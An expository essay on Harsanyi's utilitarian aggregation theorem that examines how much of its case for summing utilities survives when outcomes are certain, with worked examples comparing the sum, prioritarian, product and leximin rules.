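# Adding up people's utilities when outcomes are certain: what is left of Harsanyi's case for the sum

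## What do utility numbers measure, and what does it mean to add them?

A utility function represents a person's preferences with numbers, giving higher numbers to the things the person prefers more. Economists use utility functions to describe how one person chooses. They also matter in ethics and in social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. A government, a hospital or a parent often has to choose for several people who want different things. One old proposal, which the utilitarians made famous, is to add up everybody's utility and pick the option with the largest total.

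The best-known formal argument for adding utilities, published by the economist John Harsanyi in 1955, rests on premises about choices among gambles. This was new, since the classical utilitarians (Bentham, Jevons, Edgeworth) ignored risk when they defended the sum. *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, by Mongin and Pivato, recounts that the main theorems of welfare economics in Harsanyi's day also assumed that everyone knows for certain what they will get. This raises the question of how much Harsanyi's argument can help a decision maker who knows exactly what each option will bring, and whose figures for people's utilities were not derived from choices among gambles. If it can't help much, some other argument has to support the sum.

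### Order, zero point and unit

An outcome is a fully specified result that involves no chance. A lottery, which many authors call a prospect, is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The users are the people on whose behalf someone decides, and the decision maker is the person, institution or machine that ranks the options for them.

Decision theorists usually assume that a person's preferences are complete (the person can compare any two options) and transitive (if they like B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, they like C at least as much as A). If both hold over a finite set of options, the person can rank the options from worst to best, and numbers can represent the ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who ranks Amsterdam lowest, then Bangkok, then Cardiff. The numbers 1, 2, 3 represent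 that ranking, and so do 1, 2, 100. Utility is ordinal when only the order of the numbers has meaning, so any change that preserves the order gives an equally good set of numbers.

Ordinal utilities can't be meaningfully added, because they represent only how each person ranks the options. Suppose option X gives one user a utility of 2 and another user 4, while option Y gives them 0 and 5. X has the higher total, 6 to 5. Replacing the second user's 5 with 10 still represents that user's ranking of Y above X equally well, but now Y has the higher total, 10 to 6.

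Cardinal utility carries more information because differences between its values are meaningful. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so a cardinal utility function u can be replaced only by a·u + b, with a positive. Shifting one person's zero point doesn't affect which outcome has the larger sum. If we add 100 to both of the second user's original numbers, X still wins by one. But changing one person's unit can change the ranking. If we multiply only the second user's original numbers by 3, the totals become 14 for X and 15 for Y. For this reason Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, define the classical sum so that each person may have a separate zero point but all must share one unit. Adding utilities therefore requires both a cardinal scale for each person and a common unit across people, and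 having one doesn't guarantee the other.

### A scale built from gambles

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out what is now the usual way to get a cardinal scale. It requires a person's preferences over lotteries to meet four conditions. Two are completeness and transitivity. Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that if the person likes B at least as much as A, they also like a lottery between B and any third option C at least as much as a lottery between A and C with the same chance of C.

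Their theorem is that a person's preferences meet these four conditions exactly when there is a function u on outcomes such that the person ranks every lottery by its expected utility,

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₖu(Oₖ),

where p₁ is the probability of outcome O₁, and so on. The function u is unique apart from its zero point and unit. Such numbers are called vNM utilities.

We can find the traveller's utilities by setting Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, then offering a choice between Bangkok for sure and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. We adjust the chances until the traveller is indifferent. In the encyclopedia's example this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, so Bangkok gets 0.75. Suppose the same procedure puts a fourth city, Dublin, at 0.4. An even chance of Bangkok or Dublin must then be worth 0.575, because replacing each city with its equivalent lottery gives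 a 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.4 chance of Cardiff, and Amsterdam otherwise. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) carry out the same substitution with fruit in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. The traveller should therefore prefer a 60 per cent chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, to the even chance of Bangkok or Dublin. If we instead set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok moves to 4 and Dublin to 2.6, but all these comparisons stay the same.

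Not everyone has such a scale. In a case due to the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $2,400 for sure to a lottery with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, but also prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. The second pair of options is the first pair with a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 removed from each, so these preferences violate independence and no assignment of vNM utilities fits them.

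The theorem starts only from a person's ordering of lotteries. Even if the person satisfies all four conditions, that ordering fixes the spacing of u only once we decide to represent lotteries by expected utility. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, point out that the square of expected utility (when no value is negative) or its exponential represents the ordering just as faithfully, so they call u "relatively cardinal". The traveller's 0.75 is certainly a fact about which gambles the traveller accepts. It is a further claim that the number also measures how much the traveller likes Bangkok, and economists have argued about that since the 1940s.

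### Two meanings of "utility over outcomes"

The scale of a vNM utility function is constructed using lotteries, but the function itself is defined over outcomes. In *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem*, for example, Hänni (2023) takes each outcome to be a complete deterministic history of the world and writes u as a function from such histories to numbers, so no probability appears in its domain.

So the phrase can mean two things that look the same on paper. One is a function that assigns numbers to outcomes, where the spacing between the numbers comes from gambles, as above. The other is a function whose spacing comes from somewhere else: a rating out of ten, a judgement that one improvement matters as much to someone as another, or a stipulation by whoever built the model.

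Suppose the traveller, asked to rate the cities from 0 to 10 with no mention of chance, gives Amsterdam 0, Bangkok 4 and Cardiff 10. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, Bangkok's rating is 0.4, while its vNM number from the gambles was 0.75. This difference need not mean the traveller is confused, since someone who finds Bangkok rather ordinary may still hate to risk ending up in Amsterdam. If the traveller grew more nervous about gambles but thought no differently about the cities, Bangkok's vNM number would rise and its rating would stay the same.

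For a single person choosing among certain outcomes, the discrepancy is harmless, because Cardiff has the highest number in both sets. With two people, it can change which option has the higher total. Suppose a second traveller has exactly the same numbers, and the two share a unit. On the vNM scale, sending both to Bangkok totals 1.5, and sending one to Cardiff and the other to Amsterdam totals 1. On the ratings, the totals are 0.8 and 1, so the second option now has the higher total, even though no gamble is on offer and neither traveller has changed their ranking of the cities.

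Fleurbaey and Mongin state the general point formally. Let uᵢ be person i's vNM function and uᵢ* the measure of that person's welfare that a classical utilitarian would want to add. If both represent the person's ranking of outcomes, it follows only that one is an increasing function of the other. So a proof that the decision maker must add the uᵢ does not show that anyone should add the uᵢ*.

A decision maker who has vNM utilities can still appeal to Harsanyi's theorem when today's options are certain, because a certain outcome is a lottery with a probability of 1. Whether the theorem's premises are acceptable is a separate question. The theorem does not automatically apply to utilities that come from ratings, strength of preference or stipulation.

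Even without chance, utility can have a cardinal scale if people can compare how strongly they prefer things. In 1936 the mathematician Franz Alt showed how such comparisons could yield one without lotteries. But if preferences are only rankings, there is no such scale when outcomes are certain. According to a forum post, *Total utilitarianism is fine*, a person whose utility is x, where x is an amount of some good, and a person whose utility is x² have the same preferences in a deterministic world. Their preferences differ only over gambles, where the second will accept a 25 per cent chance of one unit in place of half a unit for sure.

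### Who asks the question

Much of the recent interest comes from people who build AI systems for many users. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), on training language models when users disagree, cites Harsanyi's theorem as the reason for adding users' utilities, but concedes in a footnote that its utilities concern deterministic outcomes, whereas the theorem concerns lotteries. The footnote does not settle which of the two meanings of utility applies, and the justification for adding depends on that. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) scales each stakeholder's list of priorities to the same length, averages the lists and identifies the result with utilitarian welfare, while acknowledging that someone has to choose the common scale. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives training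 methods that maximise the sum subject to limits on the harm to any person or group. In control engineering, *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) makes the choice of rule depend on what can be compared across people. When only rankings are available, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that, with three or more options, no method of combining them can respect unanimity, ignore irrelevant alternatives and avoid making one person a dictator.

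### The sum and its rivals

Adding people's utilities is one of several ways to use them to compare outcomes. Suppose a decision maker has to choose among three outcomes for two users, Ada and Ben, and that for now the utility numbers have whatever meaning each rule requires.

| Outcome | Ada | Ben | Sum | Weighted sum (Ada × 2) | Product | Sum of square roots | Worse-off user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
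| P | 1 | 12 | **13** | 14 | 12 | 4.46 | 1 |
| Q | 3 | 9 | 12 | **15** | **27** | **4.73** | 3 |
| R | 4 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 24 | 4.45 | **4** |

The sum rule ranks outcomes by their unweighted total utility and picks P, where Ben does very well and Ada does badly. A weighted sum rule multiplies each person's utility by a fixed weight before adding, and it picks Q when Ada's weight is 2. Doubling Ada's weight has the same effect as measuring her utility in units half the size, so we can't settle the weights without settling the units.

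The product rule multiplies the utilities and also picks Q. It makes sense only if no utility is negative, and if anyone's utility is zero, the whole product is zero. *GTAlign* (2025), a method for training AI assistants, uses a version of this rule so that neglecting either the user or the language model brings the total to zero. It measures social welfare as the square root of U × L, where U is the user's welfare and L is the language model's.

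A prioritarian rule applies a concave function, one that rises ever more slowly, to each utility and then adds the results, so the same gain counts for more when it goes to someone with less. The table uses the square root, which ranks Q first. With logarithms, the rule ranks outcomes just as the product does, provided all utilities are positive. Leximin ranks outcomes by the utility of the worst-off person, breaking ties by the next worst-off, and so on. It ranks R first because the worse-off user has 4 there.

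The rules also differ in which outcomes they can select. If the options are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), the product rule and leximin both select (4, 4). No weighted sum does, because for any weights one of the other two outcomes scores higher.

Each rule depends on a different feature of the utility scale. Adding 10 to all of Ada's numbers changes only her zero point. The sum still picks P and the weighted sum still picks Q, but the product, the square roots and leximin all switch to P, since Ada no longer looks badly off. Doubling Ada's original numbers instead doubles every product, so the product rule's choice stays the same, while the plain sum switches from P to Q.

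A more drastic change is to replace everyone's utility by its square root. Each person's ranking of the outcomes stays the same, but the plain sum of the new numbers is the prioritarian total of the old ones. Fleurbaey and Mongin credit the economist John Weymark with a similar objection to Harsanyi, that if the numbers only represent rankings, the choice between a straight sum and a curved one is arbitrary. A decision maker who wants to choose between adding utilities and giving priority to the worse off must first say what determines the spacing of the numbers.

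## What does Harsanyi's theorem prove, and where does it use lotteries?

The premises of Harsanyi's theorem are all about lotteries, but its conclusion is a formula about outcomes. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, assumes that every user ranks lotteries by expected utility and that the decision maker does too. Write u₁, u₂, …, uₙ for the users' vNM utilities and u₀ for the decision maker's. The remaining premise, Pareto indifference, connects them: if every user is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the decision maker. It follows that there are fixed numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b such that, for every outcome O,

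u₀(O) = a₁u₁(O) + a₂u₂(O) + … + aₙuₙ(O) + b.

The constant b adds the same amount to every option, so it never affects a comparison. The converse also holds, so if everyone ranks lotteries by expected utility, Pareto indifference holds exactly when u₀ has this form (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015, *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*).

### The weights

So far the weights can have any sign. Hänni gives the example of a decision maker whose utility is minus the sum of everyone's utilities. This person wants the users to do as badly as possible, but is still indifferent whenever all of them are, so Pareto indifference holds.

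Under the stronger premise that the decision maker likes one lottery at least as much as another whenever every user does, we can choose weights that are all zero or positive. The decision maker could still adopt the first user's utilities and ignore everyone else. The full form of Lottery Pareto adds that the decision maker must strictly prefer one lottery to another if it is better for at least one user and at least as good for all of them. We can then choose weights that are all positive. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi's 1955 argument used the indifference version, and he suggested the strong version in a footnote.

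The weights are unique only if, for each user, there are two lotteries between which that user has a preference and all the others are indifferent. If two users have identical utilities, weights of 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 3 and −1 all produce the same ranking. Even unique weights don't measure how much each user counts, because they depend on the units chosen for each user's utility. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, note that Harsanyi does not identify the weights, and they add axioms to determine them.

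### A proof with fruit

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the two-person case by dividing fruit between Ann and Bob. Their argument is easier to follow with numbers filled in.

Ann and Bob each care only about their own fruit, and both like bananas best and coconuts least. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of a banana and a 25 per cent chance of a coconut. Bob is indifferent between a strawberry and a lottery with a 50 per cent chance of each. If a coconut has utility 0 and a banana has utility 1 for both of them, an apple has utility 0.75 for Ann and a strawberry has utility 0.5 for Bob. These utilities are probabilities from the lotteries, so the proof uses lotteries before the decision maker makes any choice. The problem is to find the decision maker's utility for giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

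1. The decision maker needs a scale. Two bananas is the best allocation and two coconuts the worst, so we set them at 1 and 0. By continuity, any other allocation is exactly as good as some chance of two bananas, with two coconuts otherwise, and that chance is its utility. Suppose this puts "banana for Ann, coconut for Bob" at 0.6 and "coconut for Ann, banana for Bob" at 0.4. Without lotteries we could say that both allocations lie between the best and the worst, but not how far up.

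2. Now let Bob have a coconut whatever happens. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a 75 per cent chance of a banana, and Bob is unaffected, so by lottery Pareto the decision maker is indifferent too. A banana for Ann alone is worth 0.6, so an apple for Ann alone is worth 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. This step compares a certain allocation with a gamble, so we can't state it without lotteries.

3. The same reasoning for Bob, with Ann holding a coconut, puts a strawberry for Bob alone at 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. It needs lotteries for the same reason.

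4. Next, toss a fair coin and compare two ways of using it.

| | Ann, heads | Bob, heads | Ann, tails | Bob, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together | apple | strawberry | coconut | coconut |
| Apart | apple | coconut | coconut | strawberry |

Ann and Bob win or lose together in the first gamble, while exactly one of them wins in the second. But in both gambles Ann has an even chance of an apple and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. Each is indifferent between the gambles, so by lottery Pareto the decision maker is indifferent as well. No pair of certain allocations could replace these lotteries in this argument.

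5. It remains to compare expected utilities. "Apart" is worth half of 0.45 plus half of 0.2, which is 0.325. "Together" is worth half of the unknown number plus half of 0. The unknown number is therefore 0.65, and here the decision maker's own expected utility does the work, since we have averaged utilities using probabilities.

The answer, 0.65, equals 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5, a weighted sum of Ann's utility and Bob's. The weights are the numbers that the decision maker gave to a banana for Ann alone and a banana for Bob alone. If we repeat the coin toss with bananas for both people, "Together" is worth 0.5 and "Apart" is worth half of 0.6 plus half of 0.4. Lottery Pareto requires these two values to be equal, so the weights had to add up to 1. Because the unit of each person's scale is arbitrary, we can multiply Ann's numbers by 0.6 and Bob's by 0.4, which turns the weighted sum into a plain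 sum.

If we delete every lottery from this proof, two facts remain, both only about the order in which the decision maker ranks allocations. Two bananas is the best allocation and two coconuts the worst. The decision maker also ranks allocations in Ann's order if Bob's fruit stays the same, and in Bob's order if Ann's fruit stays the same.

### What the gambles exclude

The lotteries in steps 2 and 3 serve a different purpose from the coin toss in step 4, as we can see by considering decision makers who don't add vNM utilities.

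Suppose a decision maker dislikes inequality, and values an allocation at the average of Ann's and Bob's utilities minus one eighth of the gap between them. More for either person always raises this value, so the decision maker never breaks outcome Pareto. But with bananas as the prizes, "Together" is worth 0.5 and "Apart" only 0.375, because "Apart" is sure to leave one person with a banana and the other with a coconut. The decision maker prefers "Together" although neither Ann nor Bob does. (Whether that is a fault in the decision maker or in lottery Pareto is a matter of dispute.)

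A prioritarian who averages the square roots of the two utilities is indifferent between the coin-toss gambles when the prizes are bananas, since both are worth 0.5. But if Bob has a coconut and only Ann's fruit varies, an apple for Ann is worth half the square root of 0.75, about 0.43, while a 75 per cent chance of a banana for her is worth 0.375. The prioritarian therefore prefers the apple, even though Ann is indifferent between the two options and Bob is unaffected.

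So the coin toss requires the decision maker to add up some quantity across people, and the one-person gambles require that quantity to be vNM utility. Someone who accepts only the coin toss argument could still be a prioritarian.

### More people and fewer outcomes

The fruit proof assumes that any fruit for Ann can go with any fruit for Bob. Peitler and Schlag write that Harsanyi's original proof contains a mistake. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe a related problem, which may be the same one. They say the proof depends on free recombination of people's outcomes, an assumption that Harsanyi made explicit only in 1992. They think the assumption is harmless in ethics, where we can consider situations that are merely logically possible. The theorem as stated above holds without it.

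Hänni proves this for any finite number of users and outcomes. Each utility function can be written as a list of numbers, one per outcome. If u₀ is not a weighted sum of the users' lists plus a constant, then by linear algebra there is a way to shift probability among outcomes that changes the decision maker's expected utility but no user's. Shifting a little probability this way, starting from the lottery that gives every outcome an equal chance, produces a new lottery. Every user is indifferent between the two lotteries but the decision maker isn't, which contradicts Pareto indifference. Because the proof works by shifting probability, it can't be used when the only options are certain outcomes.

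Peitler and Schlag's proof shows how this generalises the coin toss. Suppose that every user's utilities satisfy u(d) = u(a) + u(b) − u(c). Then every user is indifferent between an even chance of a or b and an even chance of c or d. The decision maker must also be indifferent, so the decision maker's utility u₀ satisfies the same equation. In the fruit example, d is the apple and the strawberry, c is the two coconuts, and a and b are the allocations in which only one person wins.

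With few outcomes there may be no such coincidences, and then Pareto indifference rules nothing out. Suppose the utilities for Ada and Ben in the earlier table are vNM utilities: 1 and 12 in P, 3 and 9 in Q, and 4 and 6 in R. No two different lotteries over P, Q and R leave both users indifferent. Every possible u₀ is therefore a weighted sum of some kind, but the weights can be negative. For example, a decision maker who values R at 1 and P and Q at 0 has weights of −1 for Ada and −2/3 for Ben.

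Lottery Pareto excludes those negative weights, but only by comparing a certain outcome with a gamble. An even chance of P or R gives Ada an expected utility of 2.5 and Ben 9. Q gives them 3 and 9, so it is better for Ada and equally good for Ben, yet this decision maker prefers the gamble. Comparing only P, Q and R would not reveal the violation, because every change among them that helps one person hurts the other. So even ruling out negative weights can require lotteries.

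### Keeping lotteries and dropping expected utility

Harsanyi's proof uses lotteries and assumes that people rank them by expected utility. In *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020) keep the lotteries but drop the assumption about expected utility. They add an assumption that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't need, that we can compare how well off different people are. A personal lottery is the set of chances that a lottery gives to one person, and a single ranking covers all the personal lotteries that anyone might face. This ranking must be transitive, but it can violate completeness, continuity and independence.

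They then put three conditions on how the decision maker ranks lotteries for a whole group:

- If each person faces the same personal lottery under two options, the options are equally good.
- If an option guarantees that everyone ends up equally well off, the decision maker judges it as any one member of the group would.
- Swapping people's positions in one branch of a lottery makes no difference.

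For any ranking of personal lotteries, exactly one group ranking meets these conditions. To see why, suppose Ann is certain to do well and Bob is certain to do badly. We can split this outcome into two equally likely branches and swap Ann and Bob in the second. By the swapping condition, the result is equally good, and a coin toss now determines which of them does well. Each has an even chance of doing well, just as they would if the toss determined whether both do well or both do badly, so that second lottery is equally good too. Because Ann and Bob are certain to end up equally well off in the second lottery, the decision maker should judge it as Ann would judge her own even chance of doing well.

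In general, the decision maker has to rank options the way someone would if they had an equal chance of being each person in the group. Harsanyi's separate argument about an impartial observer starts from that idea, whereas McCarthy and colleagues derive it. Their derivation uses the move from "Apart" to "Together", the central step of the fruit proof, without assuming that anyone ranks lotteries by expected utility.

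They don't get a sum at this stage. One of their examples has four people and a ranking of personal lotteries that gives less weight to unlikely good results. A gamble's score is the square of the chance of getting at least one unit of welfare, plus the square of the chance of getting at least two units, and so on. If each person has an equal chance of being anyone in the group, the scores are as follows.

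| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Total welfare | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 0.81 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.25 |
| D | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.31 |

The decision maker prefers A to B but D to C. In each comparison, the choice doesn't affect persons 3 and 4, and persons 1 and 2 face the same trade-off both times, so no sum of individual utilities can produce this pattern. The pattern matches the Allais preferences described earlier, with people in place of chances.

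McCarthy and colleagues show that if the ranking of personal lotteries also satisfies independence, the decision maker ranks options by expected total utility. Unless that ranking is also complete and continuous, the utilities may have to be lists of numbers instead of single numbers. Leximin counts as a sum in this extended sense, because it comes from a ranking of personal lotteries that satisfies independence but not continuity. When the personal ranking meets all the usual conditions, we get Harsanyi's formula with ordinary numbers. It then follows that the decision maker ranks lotteries by expected utility and obeys lottery Pareto, both of which Harsanyi assumed.

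Given the three conditions, independence is also essentially equivalent to lottery Pareto, and to the requirement that unaffected people make no difference. So anyone who rejects independence because of Allais would also have to give up lottery Pareto or one of the three conditions. The equivalence also means that lottery Pareto can replace independence as an explicit assumption. The sum follows from lottery Pareto (in a form adapted to incomplete rankings) and the swapping condition for groups of different sizes.

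Completeness seems to matter least. Danan and colleagues use Harsanyi's setting, without comparisons between people, but let both the users and the decision maker leave some pairs of lotteries unranked. With a Pareto condition and a technical assumption, they still get a set of weighted sums with no negative weights. The decision maker ranks one lottery at least as high as another only when every sum in the set is at least as high for the first as for the second.

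McCarthy and colleagues also show that if we don't yet know how people rank gambles, their three conditions imply only that swapping people makes no difference to how we rank certain outcomes for a fixed group. Any impartial ranking is allowed, including leximin and a rule that considers only how well off the worst-off person is. Dropping the lotteries therefore leaves only impartiality, whereas dropping expected utility but keeping the lotteries still leaves one correct group ranking for each attitude to risk. I take this as good evidence that Harsanyi's theorem depends more on lotteries than on the expected utility axioms, though the sum still requires independence or a condition with the same effect.

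### When the Pareto condition holds only roughly

A real decision maker might not respect unanimity in every comparison. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, keeps expected utility for everyone and relaxes the Pareto condition by an amount ε. If every user likes x at least as much as y, the decision maker may still prefer y, but only slightly:

u₀(x) ≥ u₀(y) − ε.

Nascimento proves that this holds exactly when some weighted sum of the users' utilities with no negative weights, plus a constant, is within ε/2 of u₀ for every option. If we relax only Pareto indifference, the same bound holds but the weights can be negative. With finitely many outcomes, the distance from u₀ to the nearest sum with no negative weights is exactly half the largest violation.

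For the decision maker who dislikes unequal fruit, the largest violation is the one with bananas, where "Together" is worth 0.5 and "Apart" 0.375, so ε is 0.125. Half of Ann's utility plus half of Bob's, minus 0.0625, is always within 0.0625 of this decision maker's values. If one option scores more than 0.125 higher than another on that sum, the decision maker prefers it too. If the gap is smaller, the decision maker may prefer the other option.

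The approximation isn't always informative. In one of Nascimento's examples, two users have exactly opposed preferences about the first of three outcomes and are both indifferent between the other two. The decision maker gives the third outcome a utility of 1 and the others 0. The violation, ε, is then as large as the range of u₀, and no weighted sum approximates u₀ better than a constant does. If the decision maker instead gives the second outcome 0.9, ε falls to 0.1 and a useful approximation exists. The size of ε also depends on the decision maker's scale (though not on the users' scales), so a value of 0.1 is hard to interpret without knowing the gap between the decision maker's highest and lowest utilities.

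Nascimento's result also relies on lotteries, because ε has to bound Pareto violations among gambles as well as outcomes. The decision maker who dislikes unequal fruit never violates Pareto when choosing between certain allocations, so someone who checked only those allocations might wrongly conclude that the decision maker was adding up Ann's and Bob's utilities.

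## What remains of the argument when every outcome is certain?

Without lotteries, Harsanyi's assumption about expected utility requires only that the users and the decision maker can rank outcomes completely and transitively. Lottery Pareto reduces to outcome Pareto, under which an outcome is better overall if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Pareto indifference still applies, but only to outcomes.

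### What outcome Pareto requires

Suppose each user has one fixed utility function. Two outcomes that give everyone the same utilities must then tie, however much they differ in other ways, so the decision maker's ranking can depend only on the users' utilities. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, note that Pareto indifference is enough for this. They need a further independence condition only if the rule must also cover cases where the users have different utility functions. Outcome Pareto adds that an outcome moves up the ranking if someone's utility rises and nobody's falls. If numbers W can represent the decision maker's ranking at all, they have the form

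W(O) = f(u₁(O), u₂(O), …, uₙ(O)),

where f rises whenever one user's utility rises and the others stay the same. Any such f satisfies both conditions. Harsanyi's premises force f to be a weighted sum, but here it can be any increasing function.

We need Pareto indifference as well as outcome Pareto. *A note on affine aggregation* (De Meyer and Mongin, 1995) gives an example with two users who always want opposite things. Suppose they disagree about how high a wall should be and neither cares about its colour. No wall is better for one of them and at least as good for the other, so a decision maker who ranks walls only by colour satisfies outcome Pareto. Pareto indifference rules out this ranking, because both users are indifferent between a red wall and a blue wall of the same height.

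The sum rule passes both tests, as does any weighted sum with positive weights. So does a prioritarian rule, and so does the decision maker who subtracts an eighth of the gap between Ann and Bob. The product rule passes if all utilities are positive. (If Ada has 0, the product is 0 whether Ben has 5 or 10, which breaks outcome Pareto.)

Some rules that pass aren't sums of any kind. Blackorby and colleagues describe one, related to the Gini index of inequality, that for three users multiplies the highest utility by 1, the middle one by 3 and the lowest by 5 before adding. Suppose Ada and Ben can have (4, 4) or (3, 6), and a third user, Cleo, gets the same either way. If Cleo has 0, the scores are 16 and 15, so (4, 4) ranks higher. If Cleo has 10, the scores are 42 and 43, so (3, 6) ranks higher. The ranking therefore depends on Cleo's utility, even though the choice doesn't affect her.

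Harsanyi's premises exclude this pattern even if we doubt that vNM utilities measure welfare. Mongin and Pivato point out that the theorem still yields a sum of increasing functions, one for each user, whatever numbers we use for the users' preferences, so trade-offs within a group don't depend on people outside it. Outcome Pareto alone doesn't guarantee this independence.

Leximin satisfies both conditions too, but it isn't continuous. It ranks (1 + e, 1 + e) above (1, 12) for every positive e, however small, yet it ranks (1, 1) below (1, 12). Over all possible pairs of utilities, no function f represents leximin, continuous or not. For every real number m, f would have to be higher at (m, m + 2) than at (m, m + 1), and the intervals between these two values could not overlap for different m. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction, but there are more real numbers than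 fractions. With finitely many outcomes, such a function does exist, because we can number the outcomes from worst to best. For two users with whole-number utilities, adding up −10⁻ᵘ gives the leximin ranking, so in that case leximin is an extreme prioritarian rule.

The earlier outcomes P (1, 12), Q (3, 9) and R (4, 6) show how little these conditions exclude. There are thirteen ways to rank three outcomes if we allow ties, and all thirteen satisfy the conditions because Ada and Ben disagree about every pair. Harsanyi's full premises allow only seven of these rankings. None of the seven puts Q last, because lottery Pareto ranks Q above an even chance of P or R.

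### A compromise that no weighted sum selects

Suppose a television station can broadcast only in Ada's language, only in Ben's, or in a third language that both half understand. The utilities for Ada and Ben are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). Outcome Pareto doesn't rank any of these options above another, so the decision maker may choose the compromise. The product rule and leximin both select it, as does adding the square roots of the utilities, which gives 4 for the compromise and about 3.16 for each of the other options.

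No weighted sum can select the compromise. If Ada's weight is a and Ben's is 1 − a, with neither negative, the three options score 10a, 10(1 − a) and 4. The first two scores add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, which beats the compromise's 4.

If we now allow a fair coin toss between Ada's language and Ben's, it gives each of them an expected utility of 5. If these are vNM utilities, both prefer the coin toss to the compromise, so lottery Pareto requires the decision maker to prefer it too. To draw a conclusion about the certain options, we must also assume that the decision maker follows expected utility. The coin toss is then worth the average of its two results, so one of those results must be at least as good as the coin toss, and therefore better than (4, 4).

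Someone could accept lottery Pareto here and reject that last step. A decision maker who multiplies the users' expected utilities scores the coin toss at 25, the compromise at 16 and the other two options at 0, and so chooses the compromise only when there is no coin to toss. Without the coin, no option is better than the compromise for both Ada and Ben. The sum rule's verdict against the compromise thus depends on a gamble that may not be available, and Harsanyi's theorem implies that verdict only because its premises also cover unavailable lotteries.

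Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos (2023), in *A Story of Consistency*, reach a similar point by comparing the sum rule with maximin, which selects whatever is best for the worst-off person. In their framework, both rules always select something, treat users alike, select an outcome if it is everyone's favourite, and satisfy a continuity condition. They separate the two rules by letting utilities depend on a chance event. In their example, two researchers will work in a laboratory or a café, and their preferences depend on the weather. If we use the station's numbers, the laboratory gives (4, 4) in any weather, while the café gives (10, 0) in sunshine and (0, 10) in rain.

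Maximin selects the laboratory in both sunshine and rain. But if rain has an even chance, the café's expected utilities are (5, 5), and maximin applied to expected utilities selects the café. Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos prove that, among rules with the four shared properties, only the sum rule avoids such reversals. They then replace each person's expected utility with that person's worst-case utility. The café now gives (0, 0), and the sum rule reverses, since it selects the café in either weather (10 against 8) but the laboratory when applied to worst-case utilities. Only maximin avoids this second kind of reversal. A consistency condition therefore leads to the sum if we average over the possibilities, but it can lead to a quite different rule if we combine them another way.

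### Filling the space between outcomes

The role of the coin is easier to see on a graph where each outcome is a point, with Ada's utility on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical. A set of points is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The three outcomes alone are not a convex set, but the lotteries over them fill in a convex triangle. For example, a lottery that gives (10, 0) with probability p and (0, 10) otherwise has expected utilities (10p, 10 − 10p), so varying p traces the line between those two points. The compromise is the corner of the triangle nearest to (0, 0). It lies below the line joining the other two corners, so some lottery between them gives both Ada and Ben a higher expected utility.

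For given weights, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. To find the best point, we slide this line outwards until it is about to leave the set. It is then a supporting line, which touches the set and has the rest of the set on one side. Any line through (4, 4) with non-negative weights has (10, 0) or (0, 10) on its better side, so it can still slide outwards, and no such weights select the compromise. A compromise of (6, 6) would lie beyond the line joining the other two points, and any weight for Ada between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

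The same gap appears in applied work, where the numbers measure a policy's objectives instead of people's utilities. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives an example with three policies, none of which is better than another on every objective, and weighted sums find only two of them. Chebyshev scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, finds all three. With an ideal of (10, 10) and equal weights, it would also select the station's compromise, which leaves each user 6 short, because either of the other options leaves someone 10 short. Weighted sums can find every efficient corner when the attainable set is convex with flat sides. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies a class of sequential decision problems with this property and shows that every efficient corner is optimal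 for some positive weights.

Even if every choice maximises some weighted sum of utilities, this is weaker than Harsanyi's conclusion, because the weights may change with the problem, while his theorem gives one set of weights for all problems. Suppose Ada and Ben divide ten units of something, and each unit is worth 1 to whoever gets it. The product rule, which maximises the product of their utilities, selects utilities of (5, 5). This also maximises the unweighted sum, as does every other division. If each unit is worth 2 to Ben, the product rule selects (5, 10), which maximises a weighted sum only if Ada's weight is twice Ben's.

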